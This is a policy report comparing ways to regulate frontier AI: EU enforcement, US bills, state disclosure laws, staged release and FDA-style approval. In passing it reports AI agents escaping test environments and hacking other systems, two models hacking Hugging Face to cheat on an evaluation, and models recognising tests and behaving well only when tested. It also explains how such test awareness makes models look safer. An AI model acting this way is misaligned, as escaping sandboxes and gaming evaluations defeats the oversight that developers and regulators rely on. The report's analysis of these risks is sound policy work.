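The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. A developer can contest this, but the Commission may reject arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated". The developer therefore has to prove that the strictest rules should not apply. If they do apply, the developer must test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but does not need permission to sell it. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer also should not proceed until it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

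The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and run its own evaluation of a model. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require better safeguards. Where "necessary and appropriate", it can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

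No court has yet interpreted these phrases for AI. If judges follow the pesticide cases, the Commission will need solid evidence of reasonable doubt about safety, but not proof of harm. It will also have to consider the costs of a restriction. The Act sets no expiry date for restrictions, so a developer could wait much longer in Europe than under the FRONTIER Act's 90-day orders.

The first dispute may be about whether the Act applies. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month.

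The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. Developers have to run dangerous-looking tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, so the exemption makes sense for research that stays in the laboratory, but much less sense once an agent has attacked somebody else's computers. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by explicitly covering internal use.

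### Disclosure in the states

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a policy on catastrophic risk, and to publish a report on each new frontier model at release. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million.

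In California, a developer does not have to show that its model is safe, and the state cannot block a model for being dangerous. The attorney general has to prove that the developer broke a rule, for example by ignoring its own policy. A developer that publishes the required documents can release a model even if nobody knows whether it is dangerous.

California nearly adopted a stricter law in 2024. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, although he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, but the final law omitted it after the governor negotiated changes.

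The case for disclosure is that it produces evidence without stopping anything useful, and that a false alarm leads only to some paperwork. Incident reports could eventually supply some of the data that regulators lack, and outsiders can compare a company's promises with its conduct.

But a law that holds companies to their own policies also rewards vague ones, because a developer that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" can hardly break that promise, unlike one that promises to stop at a stated level of danger. Stelling and colleagues gave the companies' policies low scores, which suggests that some of them commit to little. California could reduce the problem through how it enforces the law, and Ziosi and co-authors (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect its choices to influence AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

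The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Developers would have had one set of rules in these areas, but states could not have added stricter ones if the federal rules proved too weak. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December would override stronger state laws.

The table compares the rules for blocking a model, with the status of each law or bill in early December 2026.

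| Law or bill | Who must show what | How long a block lasts | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text (in committee, revised version proposed) | The Commerce Secretary must have adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | The model can return within 45 days |
| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | The Commerce Department must persuade a court that owes it no deference | No limit reported | The model stays on sale |
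| S. 2938 (introduced, no vote) | The developer must take part in federal tests | Until it takes part | The release can go ahead |
| Senate draft (talks stalled, no text) | The government would decide, and the company could go to court | Not reported | Not settled |
| MONITOR Act (introduced) | The developer must get approval | Until approval | The model stays off the market |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The model must meet federal standards, and the Secretary can block it | Not reported | Depends on the standards |
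| EU AI Act (in force) | The Commission must show that a restriction is necessary and appropriate | No fixed limit | The model stays on sale during an inquiry |
| California, New York and Illinois (enacted) | The developer must disclose its policies and incidents | These laws rely on disclosure, not blocks | The model stays on sale |

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, lapses. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both houses.

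### A suit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's existing laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

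Plaintiffs in a civil suit normally have to show that their claims are more likely than not to be true, but this doesn't mean they must show that catastrophe is more likely than not. One test that California courts use for unfair practices weighs a practice's harm to its victims against its usefulness. A judge applying this test would have to make the same comparison as an auditor under the FRONTIER Act, but without a licensed method or a technical staff.

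The leaders' warnings are useful evidence that the companies knew of a danger but, like other expert estimates, much weaker evidence of its size.

The plaintiffs may also have trouble showing that they can sue. California generally lets private parties sue over unfair practices only if they have lost money or property as a result, and the extinction these plaintiffs fear has not yet caused any such loss. The state's supreme court made this requirement easier to meet in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue over a health insurer's policy because the association had spent staff time responding to it. If the AI plaintiffs are allowed to sue and win, the order would bind five companies but not their competitors in China.

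## Staged release and the value of waiting

Licences and court orders mostly treat release as a single decision. Staged release splits it into several decisions, which helps only if people learn something useful at each stage and can still act on it. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, first those about wilderness and recently those about AI.

### Why irreversible choices reward waiting

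In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis overlooks a drawback of irreversible choices, which is that whoever makes one gives up the chance to use information that arrives later. Economists call the value of keeping that chance quasi-option value.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the value of waiting with a forest that the owner could clear for farming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that farming would bring 100 in each of two decades. Preserving the forest would bring 40 in the first decade. In the second, it would bring 260 if the plants turn out to contain valuable medicines and 20 if they don't, with equal chances. Clearing the forest now brings 200 and preserving it for good brings 180 on average, so an ordinary analysis favours clearing. But an owner who waits a decade can keep the forest if the plants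 are valuable and clear it otherwise, which brings 220 on average.

The gain of 20 depends on somebody studying the plants. If nobody does, the owner learns nothing by waiting and should clear the forest at once. Likewise, a developer that holds back a model without planning further tests loses the benefits of an earlier release and gains little in return. Even when people do learn, the gain can be modest. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than how the researchers valued the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

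Waiting can still make sense when nobody knows the probabilities, because the information that arrives may narrow them down.

### When the prospect of learning justifies acting now

Both sides of a dispute about precaution can appeal to the value of waiting. Some people want to postpone climate policy until scientists know more, because closing a power station too early wastes money. Others want to postpone emissions, because carbon dioxide is hard to remove from the air. With AI, the same appeal can be made for delaying a model's release or for delaying restrictions on it.

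Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out when the prospect of better science should make people more careful today. They compared two societies that use the same possibly toxic product and face the same risk, but only one expects researchers to learn more about the damage. They asked whether that society should use less of the product now than the other, or more.

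A society that expects to learn can adjust later, so it has less to worry about and can use more now. But it may also receive very bad news, and using less now prepares it for that. In 1980, Larry Epstein derived a general mathematical condition that determines which of these two effects is larger, but it was hard to apply to damage that accumulates.

Gollier and colleagues found that the answer depends on the function *v* that converts consumption into wellbeing. Risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″, which measures how strongly people save against an uncertain future. The prospect of learning justifies more caution now only if

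prudence > 2 × risk aversion

For the functions economists use most, this means relative risk aversion (risk aversion multiplied by consumption) must be below 1. Published estimates run from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may well not hold. In a simulation with relative risk aversion of 0.5, going from no information to the most informative research cut today's best level of use from 10 to 4. When people also couldn't remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed, the best level fell below 2. With a value of 2 and no such limit, better information raised the best level.

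Irreversibility is therefore a firmer reason for caution than future scientific progress alone. In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich list ambiguity aversion as another reason, separate from both.

### Three models of AI adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some industries can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will come.

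In the paper's main example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. It would cost an affected industry between one and five times its output, and half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60.

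A more capable technology should spread more slowly, because it also does more damage when people misuse it and because a short delay matters little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. It should spread faster in industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

There is little reason to trust the timescale of decades. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk, which is weak evidence. They also assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so the first adopters gain nothing at first. Most importantly, they assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether every industry uses the technology or none does.

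*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) drops that last assumption. In its two-period model, harm can be discovered only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

Suppose each unit of use brings a benefit of 1 but does damage of 3 if AI is harmful, and second-period results count for 90% as much as first-period ones. If people can't learn from use whether AI is harmful, they should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 33%. If they can learn this and then stop, full adoption is worthwhile up to about 49%. At 40%, they would lose 0.2 on average in the first period and gain 0.54 on average in the second, because they would continue only if AI had proved harmless.

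If people can't stop once they adopt, a partial start is best with the same numbers. Learning through use lowers the best level of first-period adoption from 100% to 59% for optimists, who put the chance of harm at 30%, and raises it from zero to 44% for pessimists, who put it at 36%.

The two models disagree mainly about where the evidence comes from. If researchers can find the danger in a laboratory, early use adds risk without adding knowledge, but if the danger shows up only in use, nobody learns anything by waiting. Gans has in mind harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which are hard to predict from laboratory tests because they depend on how millions of people change their behaviour. But learning about the danger of a catastrophic attack through use could mean suffering one. For such harms the assumption of Acemoglu and Lensman is closer to the truth, but only if someone does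 the laboratory work during the delay.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who can learn from a limited test. The first users add the most to the chance of learning something. Under one setting of the paper's model, if a test on 100,000 users would be certain to reveal the harm, a test on 1,000 would have a 10% chance and a test on 25,000 a 50% chance. Developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and bear only a small part of the harm, so they test on too many people and release too readily.

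A tax on harm could correct this if everyone agreed about the risk. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little if the tax is charged only after harm occurs. A regulator could charge for expected harm in advance, but the right charge depends on each developer's private beliefs, which developers would misreport to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a two-stage rule works better. The regulator permits full release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. Otherwise it limits the number of test users, reviews the results, and then approves the product or has it withdrawn. They give Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of limited testing, though Anthropic's restriction was voluntary.

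This rule combines the strengths of the other two models, but it assumes that the developer can fully withdraw the product after the test. If release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues recommend simply permitting or forbidding it according to expected harm. That goes a little too far, because they represent irreversibility by giving the future no weight, which makes information worthless. In Gans's model, a small irreversible step can still be worth taking if it prevents a bigger mistake.

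All three models also require a starting probability of harm. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) is closer to the worst-case rules. Its regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how quickly, and looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result. The greatest danger is weak optimism, in which each month without bad news encourages the developer to continue, although a regulator with the same evidence would stop. The best policy lets the developer proceed freely up to a hard limit and then stops it. The regulator should move the limit only when its own view of the risk changes, so it needs its own experts.

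### Approval for some, and sandboxes

In 2009, Charles Manski proposed giving a drug's maker a temporary licence to supply a limited number of patients during trials. The FDA would adjust the limit as results came in and make a final decision when the trials ended.

Manski uses minimax regret to set the share of patients who get a new drug. Suppose an existing drug cures 50% of patients and the evidence shows only that the new one cures between 30% and 80%. Each patient who gets the new drug could lose 20 percentage points in their chance of a cure, and each who doesn't could miss out on 30. Giving the new drug to 30 ÷ (30 + 20), or 60%, of patients minimizes the largest possible regret. The regret is then at most 12 points, whichever drug is better. If a trial later raises the bottom of the range to 45%, the share rises to about 86%.

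The same formula applies to the three-option release example. If staged release were not an option, the developer would release the model to 43% of users, for a maximum regret of 51, compared with 120 for full release and 89 for holding. But this assumes that 43% of the users would do 43% of the harm. A bad drug injures the patients who take it, whereas one attacker among the 43% could start a pandemic. The first users of a dangerous model should therefore be few and carefully chosen, although a developer will learn less about attackers from people it trusts.

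A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product on a limited scale, for a limited time and under supervision. Britain's financial regulator introduced sandboxes in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since copied the idea. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) explains the purpose of sandboxes with a traffic light. The regulator divides the expected cost of wrongly stopping a product by the expected cost of wrongly allowing it. A low ratio means red, a high ratio means green, and a ratio in between means amber, or "wait-and-monitor". A sandbox limits the harm a mistake can do, which moves a product from red to amber while the regulator learns more.

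In the release example, with a 20% probability of harm, wrongly stopping a full release has an expected loss of 80 and wrongly allowing it an expected loss of 200, a ratio of 0.4. For staged release, the figures are 56 and 40, a ratio of 1.4. The width of the amber range depends on how well the available science distinguishes safe products from harmful ones. If it can't distinguish them at all, the amber range disappears, and the regulator should stop everything with a ratio below 1 and allow everything with a ratio above 1. Kaivanto notes that the approach has limits, which matter especially for sandboxes for general-purpose AI.

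### How often the developer must catch the harm

In the original example, the loss from staged release in the harmful world is only 200, which assumes the developer is good at catching harmful models.

Let *d* be the chance that the developer catches a harmful model during the limited stage and stops it before it does serious damage. If the developer misses the harm, it widens access and suffers the full loss. The value of staged release in the harmful world is therefore

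−1,000 × (1 − *d*)

and a *d* of 0.8 gives the original −200. If the probability of harm could be as high as 20%, the worst expected value of staged release is

0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 1,000 × (1 − *d*) = 56 − 200 × (1 − *d*)

Holding is worth 0, so under maxmin expected utility, staged release beats holding only if *d* is above 0.72. If *d* is 0.2, the worst expected value of staged release is −104, hardly better than the −120 of full release.

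The threshold depends heavily on the top of the probability range:

| Highest probability of harm | Staged release beats holding if *d* is above |
|---|---|
| 5% | Any value |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 40% | 0.90 |

Minimax regret is more lenient. With a range of 1% to 20%, it favours staged release if *d* is above about 0.28.

The developer has to notice the harm and stop it in time. If it has a 90% chance of noticing the harm and a 70% chance of then stopping it, *d* is only 0.63. A longer stage can raise *d*. If each month had an independent 20% chance of exposing a harmful model in time, the developer would need six months to get *d* above 0.72. But a longer stage also reduces the benefits, so the threshold would rise.

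Nobody knows *d* exactly either. If the evidence puts it between 0.5 and 0.9, a cautious regulator has to use 0.5. Staged release then has a worst-case expected value of −44, so holding the model is better. Arguing about *d* is still more productive than arguing about the probability of catastrophe, because a regulator can hire people to misuse a model during the limited stage and count how many the developer catches.

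### What the developer can still undo

A developer can withdraw a hosted model within minutes, so *d* depends mostly on how quickly the developer notices the harm. Staged release suits harms that build up over many conversations or leave traces in the developer's records, such as fraud or a long attempt to plan an attack. It is less suitable when a few answers are enough to enable the harm, because withdrawing the model doesn't erase what a user has already copied.

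The developer can also stage a hosted release by subject. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a regulator can improve on an unregulated market by keeping a technology out of the most dangerous industries until a set date. The developer could similarly let everyone use a model for ordinary work but limit its help with pathogens to approved laboratories.

If the developer releases open weights to a small group who can pass them on, it can do almost nothing to stop harm it notices later, and *d* is close to zero. The worst expected value of staged release is then −144, which is worse than for full release, because the developer gives up benefits without gaining protection. The option value of waiting is also greatest for open weights.

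A developer could host the model first and publish the weights only if nothing goes wrong. But the hosted stage could miss harms that appear only once users remove the safeguards or retrain the model. To catch these harms before publishing the weights, the developer would need to let trusted testers alter the model on the developer's secure computers.

Using a model internally is different from holding it, because the value of 0 for holding applies only if the model does nothing. A model that writes the company's code or helps to train its successor can do damage without any public release, and switching it off doesn't remove a flaw it has already introduced. If the company would use the model internally whatever it decided about release, this danger adds the same loss to all three options, so their ranking doesn't change. But it is a reason to consider a fourth option, keeping the model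 switched off until tests are complete, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does for research on more capable models.

Internal use can serve as a first stage, because employees may notice that a model deceives them or exceeds its instructions. They are much less likely to discover what a determined criminal could do with it. If employees find no problems, that is useful evidence about whether the model acts against its operators, but weak evidence about whether the public could misuse it.

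## What the borrowed rules need and what AI lacks

The rules for pesticides, drugs and banks rely on conditions that those fields took decades to build. Researchers have tests that predict harm reasonably well, and a pill stays the same after approval. Banks hold capital that absorbs losses. Regulators have their own data and staff, can keep unapproved products out of the market, and can withdraw a product that turns out to be dangerous. AI falls short on most of these six conditions, but some of the rules that regulators could borrow depend on them less than others do.

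### An FDA for AI

The best-known proposal is to copy the FDA, the American drug regulator. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested it to Congress in 2023. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, and compared the idea to drug review. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), the White House soon appeared to soften its position. The White House's June order made testing voluntary.

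*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether drug-style approval would fit frontier AI. The FDA's powers to require tests and to refuse approval strengthen each other. Companies follow its testing standards because they can't sell the drug otherwise, and the FDA uses the results to decide whether to refuse approval. Companies also want to keep the regulator's trust, because much of their profit depends on getting new drugs approved. AI developers would have the same incentive, since they release new models every few months.

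This system works partly because the FDA knows which molecule it is judging and which company is responsible for it. It knows most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and trials are large enough to measure how often they occur. It also knows when a trial is under way. Doctors and insurers help enforce its decisions, since a company can't easily sell a medicine that no doctor prescribes and no insurer covers.

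Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet. They think the greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing the tests and restrictions and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They also point out that a failed drug usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, whereas someone could steal an unreleased model and use it. A regulator might therefore have to approve large training runs as well as releases.

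Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out requiring approval in the future. The 1906 US drug law only let the government act against products already on sale, and review before sale came three decades later. Lighter rules for AI, such as incident reporting, could likewise produce the knowledge that approval requires. *Trust but Verify*, whose lead writer is Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, makes a similar case for California's disclosure law. But Carpenter and Ezell admit that learning gradually is a poor plan if society can't easily recover from the first severe harm.

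More recent critics worry that a government would misuse the power to refuse approval. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that an AI version of the FDA would probably punish companies that politicians dislike. That danger is real, but informal vetting is even easier to abuse. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision on Anthropic's models to a struggle for influence among people close to the president. Another Cato article concedes that an established approval process at least offers technical grounds, due process and some predictability, all of which it finds lacking in the White House's approach.

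### Tests that err towards reassurance

Being in a trial doesn't change how a patient's liver responds to a drug, but AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In 2026, developers reported that their models showed signs of this. Carpenter and Ezell had already raised the concern that training might teach models to behave well in tests and differently in use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 1% of tests. If the next version recognises 99% of tests, they will see misbehaviour in 0.1%, so the model will look ten times safer although it behaves no better in use. A fixed safety factor can't correct for this, because the right factor depends on the share of tests that the model recognises, and nobody can measure that share well.

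Models can also cheat. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their evaluation (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). If nobody had noticed, the testers might have mistaken the result for evidence of the skill they wanted to measure.

Low-budget tests are another source of error. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a briefing by Britain's AI Security Institute, which advises always considering how much computing power testers used before interpreting a cyber result. A regulator with a small budget could therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with a model.

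These errors mostly understate what a model can do. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do that task, but if it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have spent too little, left out a tool or given it reason to suspect a test. A success can also mislead, for instance when the exercise is much easier than a real attack. Overall, though, today's tests give a regulator better grounds for restricting a model than for declaring it safe.

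A well-written safety case doesn't solve this problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) notes that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. Time pressure and AI-written documents now make it weaker evidence of that understanding. The paper proposes that decision-makers should have to explain the safety case's argument, use it to make predictions, and state what they don't understand. A regulator could apply this cheaply by questioning the responsible executives in person.

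### A product that keeps changing

The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Carpenter and Ezell point out that developers and customers can retrain an AI model, or build software around it that gives it new abilities. A regulator's approval of a model for conversation would mean little once a customer had connected the model to laboratory equipment.

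The problem is worst for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on an attempt to make open-weight protein models safer by filtering dangerous material out of their training data. The filtering worked, but its effect did not necessarily last when someone trained the model further.

One remedy is to approve a plan for future changes along with the product, as American law has let the FDA do for medical devices since 2022. A developer could then fix small errors without another review, but would need one before giving the model a new ability such as controlling a computer.

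Another option is to supervise the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large AI developers, not particular models or uses. Bank supervisors already work this way, re-examining a bank each year regardless of how much its loans have changed. This approach would cover every version of a model, including those a company uses only internally. But a well-run company can still make a dangerous model, so the supervisor would need to test some models as well.

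### What could serve as capital

A bank's capital covers its losses. Because shareholders lose that capital first, it also gives them a reason to be careful. AI developers have money too, but it can't bring back people killed in a pandemic.

Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what happens when it fails. Even if the precautions for each of 50 dangerous models had only a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure would be about 40%.

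Spare safeguards could partly substitute for capital. Electricity grid operators plan for the sudden loss of any single major line. A regulator could similarly assume that a model's best safeguard has failed and check whether the others are enough. If a model has three independent safeguards that each stop 90% of attackers, one attacker in 1,000 gets through. If one safeguard fails, one in 100 does. A developer would need a fourth safeguard to keep the figure at one in 1,000 after a failure. This works only if the safeguards don't share a weakness. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that safeguards are improving, but that every system the institute tested remained vulnerable.

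Developers could also reserve people and equipment for emergencies. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file their emergency plans. Each plan would state what triggers a response, what the organization would then do and what resources it has committed. A regulator could check the plans with unannounced drills, for example by timing how long a developer takes to cut off a simulated attacker. These reserves would help against harm that spreads over hours or days, like a cyberattack, but not against instructions that someone has already copied.

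Insurance is a weaker substitute because insurers face the same ambiguity as regulators. If an accident would cost $10 billion and its yearly chance could be anything from 0.01% to 1%, the expected loss is between $1 million and $100 million a year. A cautious insurer would charge close to $100 million a year or refuse to cover the risk. The worst catastrophes would also cost more than any insurer could pay.

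Mengesha's registry includes a more practical version, a bond or insurance instrument that a company forfeits if it fails to act when its own stated trigger occurs. For instance, a developer might promise to suspend a model within an hour of a specified alarm or lose $500 million. Nobody would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe or wait for one. But the developer would have a reason to choose triggers that rarely occur and to avoid checking whether they had. The bond would therefore work only if a supervisor approved the triggers and could see the developer's records.

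### Supervisors with their own data

American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and regulators see at least hundreds of figures on each bank every quarter. AI supervisory bodies have far fewer staff. In the table, the European figures come from Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the UK AI Security Institute's figures come from the institute itself, and the American figures come from Transformer.

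| Body | Staff | Yearly funding | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145, including 34 in compliance and 38 in AI safety | Not reported | Compulsory where necessary since August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million | Before release, by agreement |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Less than a third of the UK institute's | About $15 million | By voluntary agreement |

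The gap is smaller per company, because the United States has more than 4,000 banks and only a few companies develop frontier AI. There are at most 15 examiners per bank on average. If all 72 people in the EU's two teams worked on ten developers, each developer would have about seven. But they have other duties, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. Touzet sensibly wants them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

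The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030. The office has at least started to use its powers, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after gaining those powers (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

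The UK institute has no regulatory powers but seems to learn more than its American counterpart. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the American centre. Voluntary access can therefore produce useful evidence, but a developer that dislikes the findings can stop cooperating.

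The American centre is in the weakest position. Its budget is half the lowest cost Prasad and Makary give for a single pivotal drug trial. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Representative Obernolte's estimate that it needs close to $100 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says it has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research, although its website carries an assessment of a Chinese model released in June. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

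The centre's mission also includes conflicting tasks. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists both evaluating risks to national security and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. A supervisor that promotes an industry will find it harder to restrict that industry's products.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests a way to start while regulators still know little. The law would first require developers to follow broad safety principles, because regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for a new technology. More specific rules would follow as regulators learned more. Regulators would need fewer technical rules at first but no fewer staff, since officials would have to watch closely how each company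 applied the principles.

### Rivals, incumbents and imports

Customs officers can seize unapproved pills, but anyone can download an open-weight model from abroad. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that such models are only months behind the best closed ones. The Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August, and NIST notes that it released the newer model's weights too. If the gap is six months, blocking a closed model delays wide access to its abilities by about six months, which helps only if defenders use that time.

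Governments have more control over training. Carpenter and Ezell note that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators could detect it, and that the cost may limit the field to a few companies. But modifying an existing model takes far less computing power, and some governments may choose not to monitor training.

One objection to strict rules is that they protect those few companies from competition. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (a critique of licensing proposals) cites a 2025 speech in which Vice President JD Vance warned that restricting AI would unfairly benefit incumbents. Fixed costs do favor large developers, since a $20 million safety review adds 0.2% to the costs of a developer that spends $10 billion but 20% to those of one that spends $100 million.

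Lawmakers can answer much of this objection by exempting small developers from the strictest duties, as the FRONTIER Act does. The exemption is reasonable while only the largest companies can build the most dangerous models. As training gets cheaper, though, a small company could build one too, and the government would then have to extend the rules to that company or pay for its tests.

Strict rules could also drive releases to other countries. Carpenter and Ezell reply that European drug regulation used to be laxer than American regulation but moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider it stricter. Companies also want access to large markets. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's code of practice. But the code requires no approval before release, so their signatures are only weak evidence of how they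 would respond to stricter rules.

The drug example is reassuring about companies that sell hosted models, because they must deal with regulators wherever they have customers. It is much less reassuring about catastrophes, because a badly tested drug mainly harms patients in the country that allows it, whereas a model released in one country can help someone attack another. Carpenter and Ezell therefore consider common international rules far more important for AI than for medicines.

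Uncertainty makes such cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which a group must pay enough to avoid a catastrophe. When players don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate, because each expects the others to give less.

### How the devices compare

The table shows how far a hosted model meets each need, insofar as the device depends on it. The power to withdraw a hosted model exists in Europe, and the American government has found ways to use such a power. A regulator may hesitate to withdraw a model once thousands of businesses rely on it, so developers should keep an older model ready to replace it.

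| Need | Evidence trigger | Safety factor | Applicant's burden | Stress test | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that predict harm | Partly met, since one bad result can be enough | Met for limits on use, unmet for test scores | Mostly unmet, since a good result proves little | Partly met | Partly met, since real use adds evidence |
| Product that stays the same | Hardly needed | Partly met | Partly met | Hardly needed if tests recur | Partly met |
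| Buffer against loss | Hardly needed | Hardly needed | Hardly needed | Mostly unmet | Partly met by starting with few users |
| Supervisor with data and staff | Partly met | Mostly met for simple limits | Mostly unmet | Partly met | Partly met |
| Control over rivals and imports | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | Less important, since it need not delay release | Unmet, but delays are short |
| Power to withdraw | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
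| **Verdict** | Workable now, but misses dangers that tests don't reveal | Workable for limits on users, spending and access | Workable for a few named dangers, premature for safety in general | Workable as a drill, not as cover for losses | Workable if the developer can catch the harm in time |

The verdict on the applicant's burden is the most debatable. If a developer had to prove that a general-purpose model was safe in every use, no honest developer could succeed, so the regulator would have to ban every model or lower the standard until approval meant nothing. A narrower burden avoids this by requiring a developer to show, for example, that its model doesn't noticeably help novices with specified steps in making a pathogen, or that independent safeguards block that help. The regulator would still have to accept that the tests might miss something.

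Evidence triggers have the opposite weakness. They suit today's tests because a regulator can act on a single alarming result, but the model stays on sale if nobody finds one. A regulator that relied on them would need to pay for its own search, since the developer has little reason to look hard.

Most of these verdicts change for open weights, because nobody can recall a published model. Defenders can still prepare for the harm, but a regulator who wants to prevent it has to act before publication. Placing the burden of proof on the applicant is the rule designed for that, though it relies heavily on tests.
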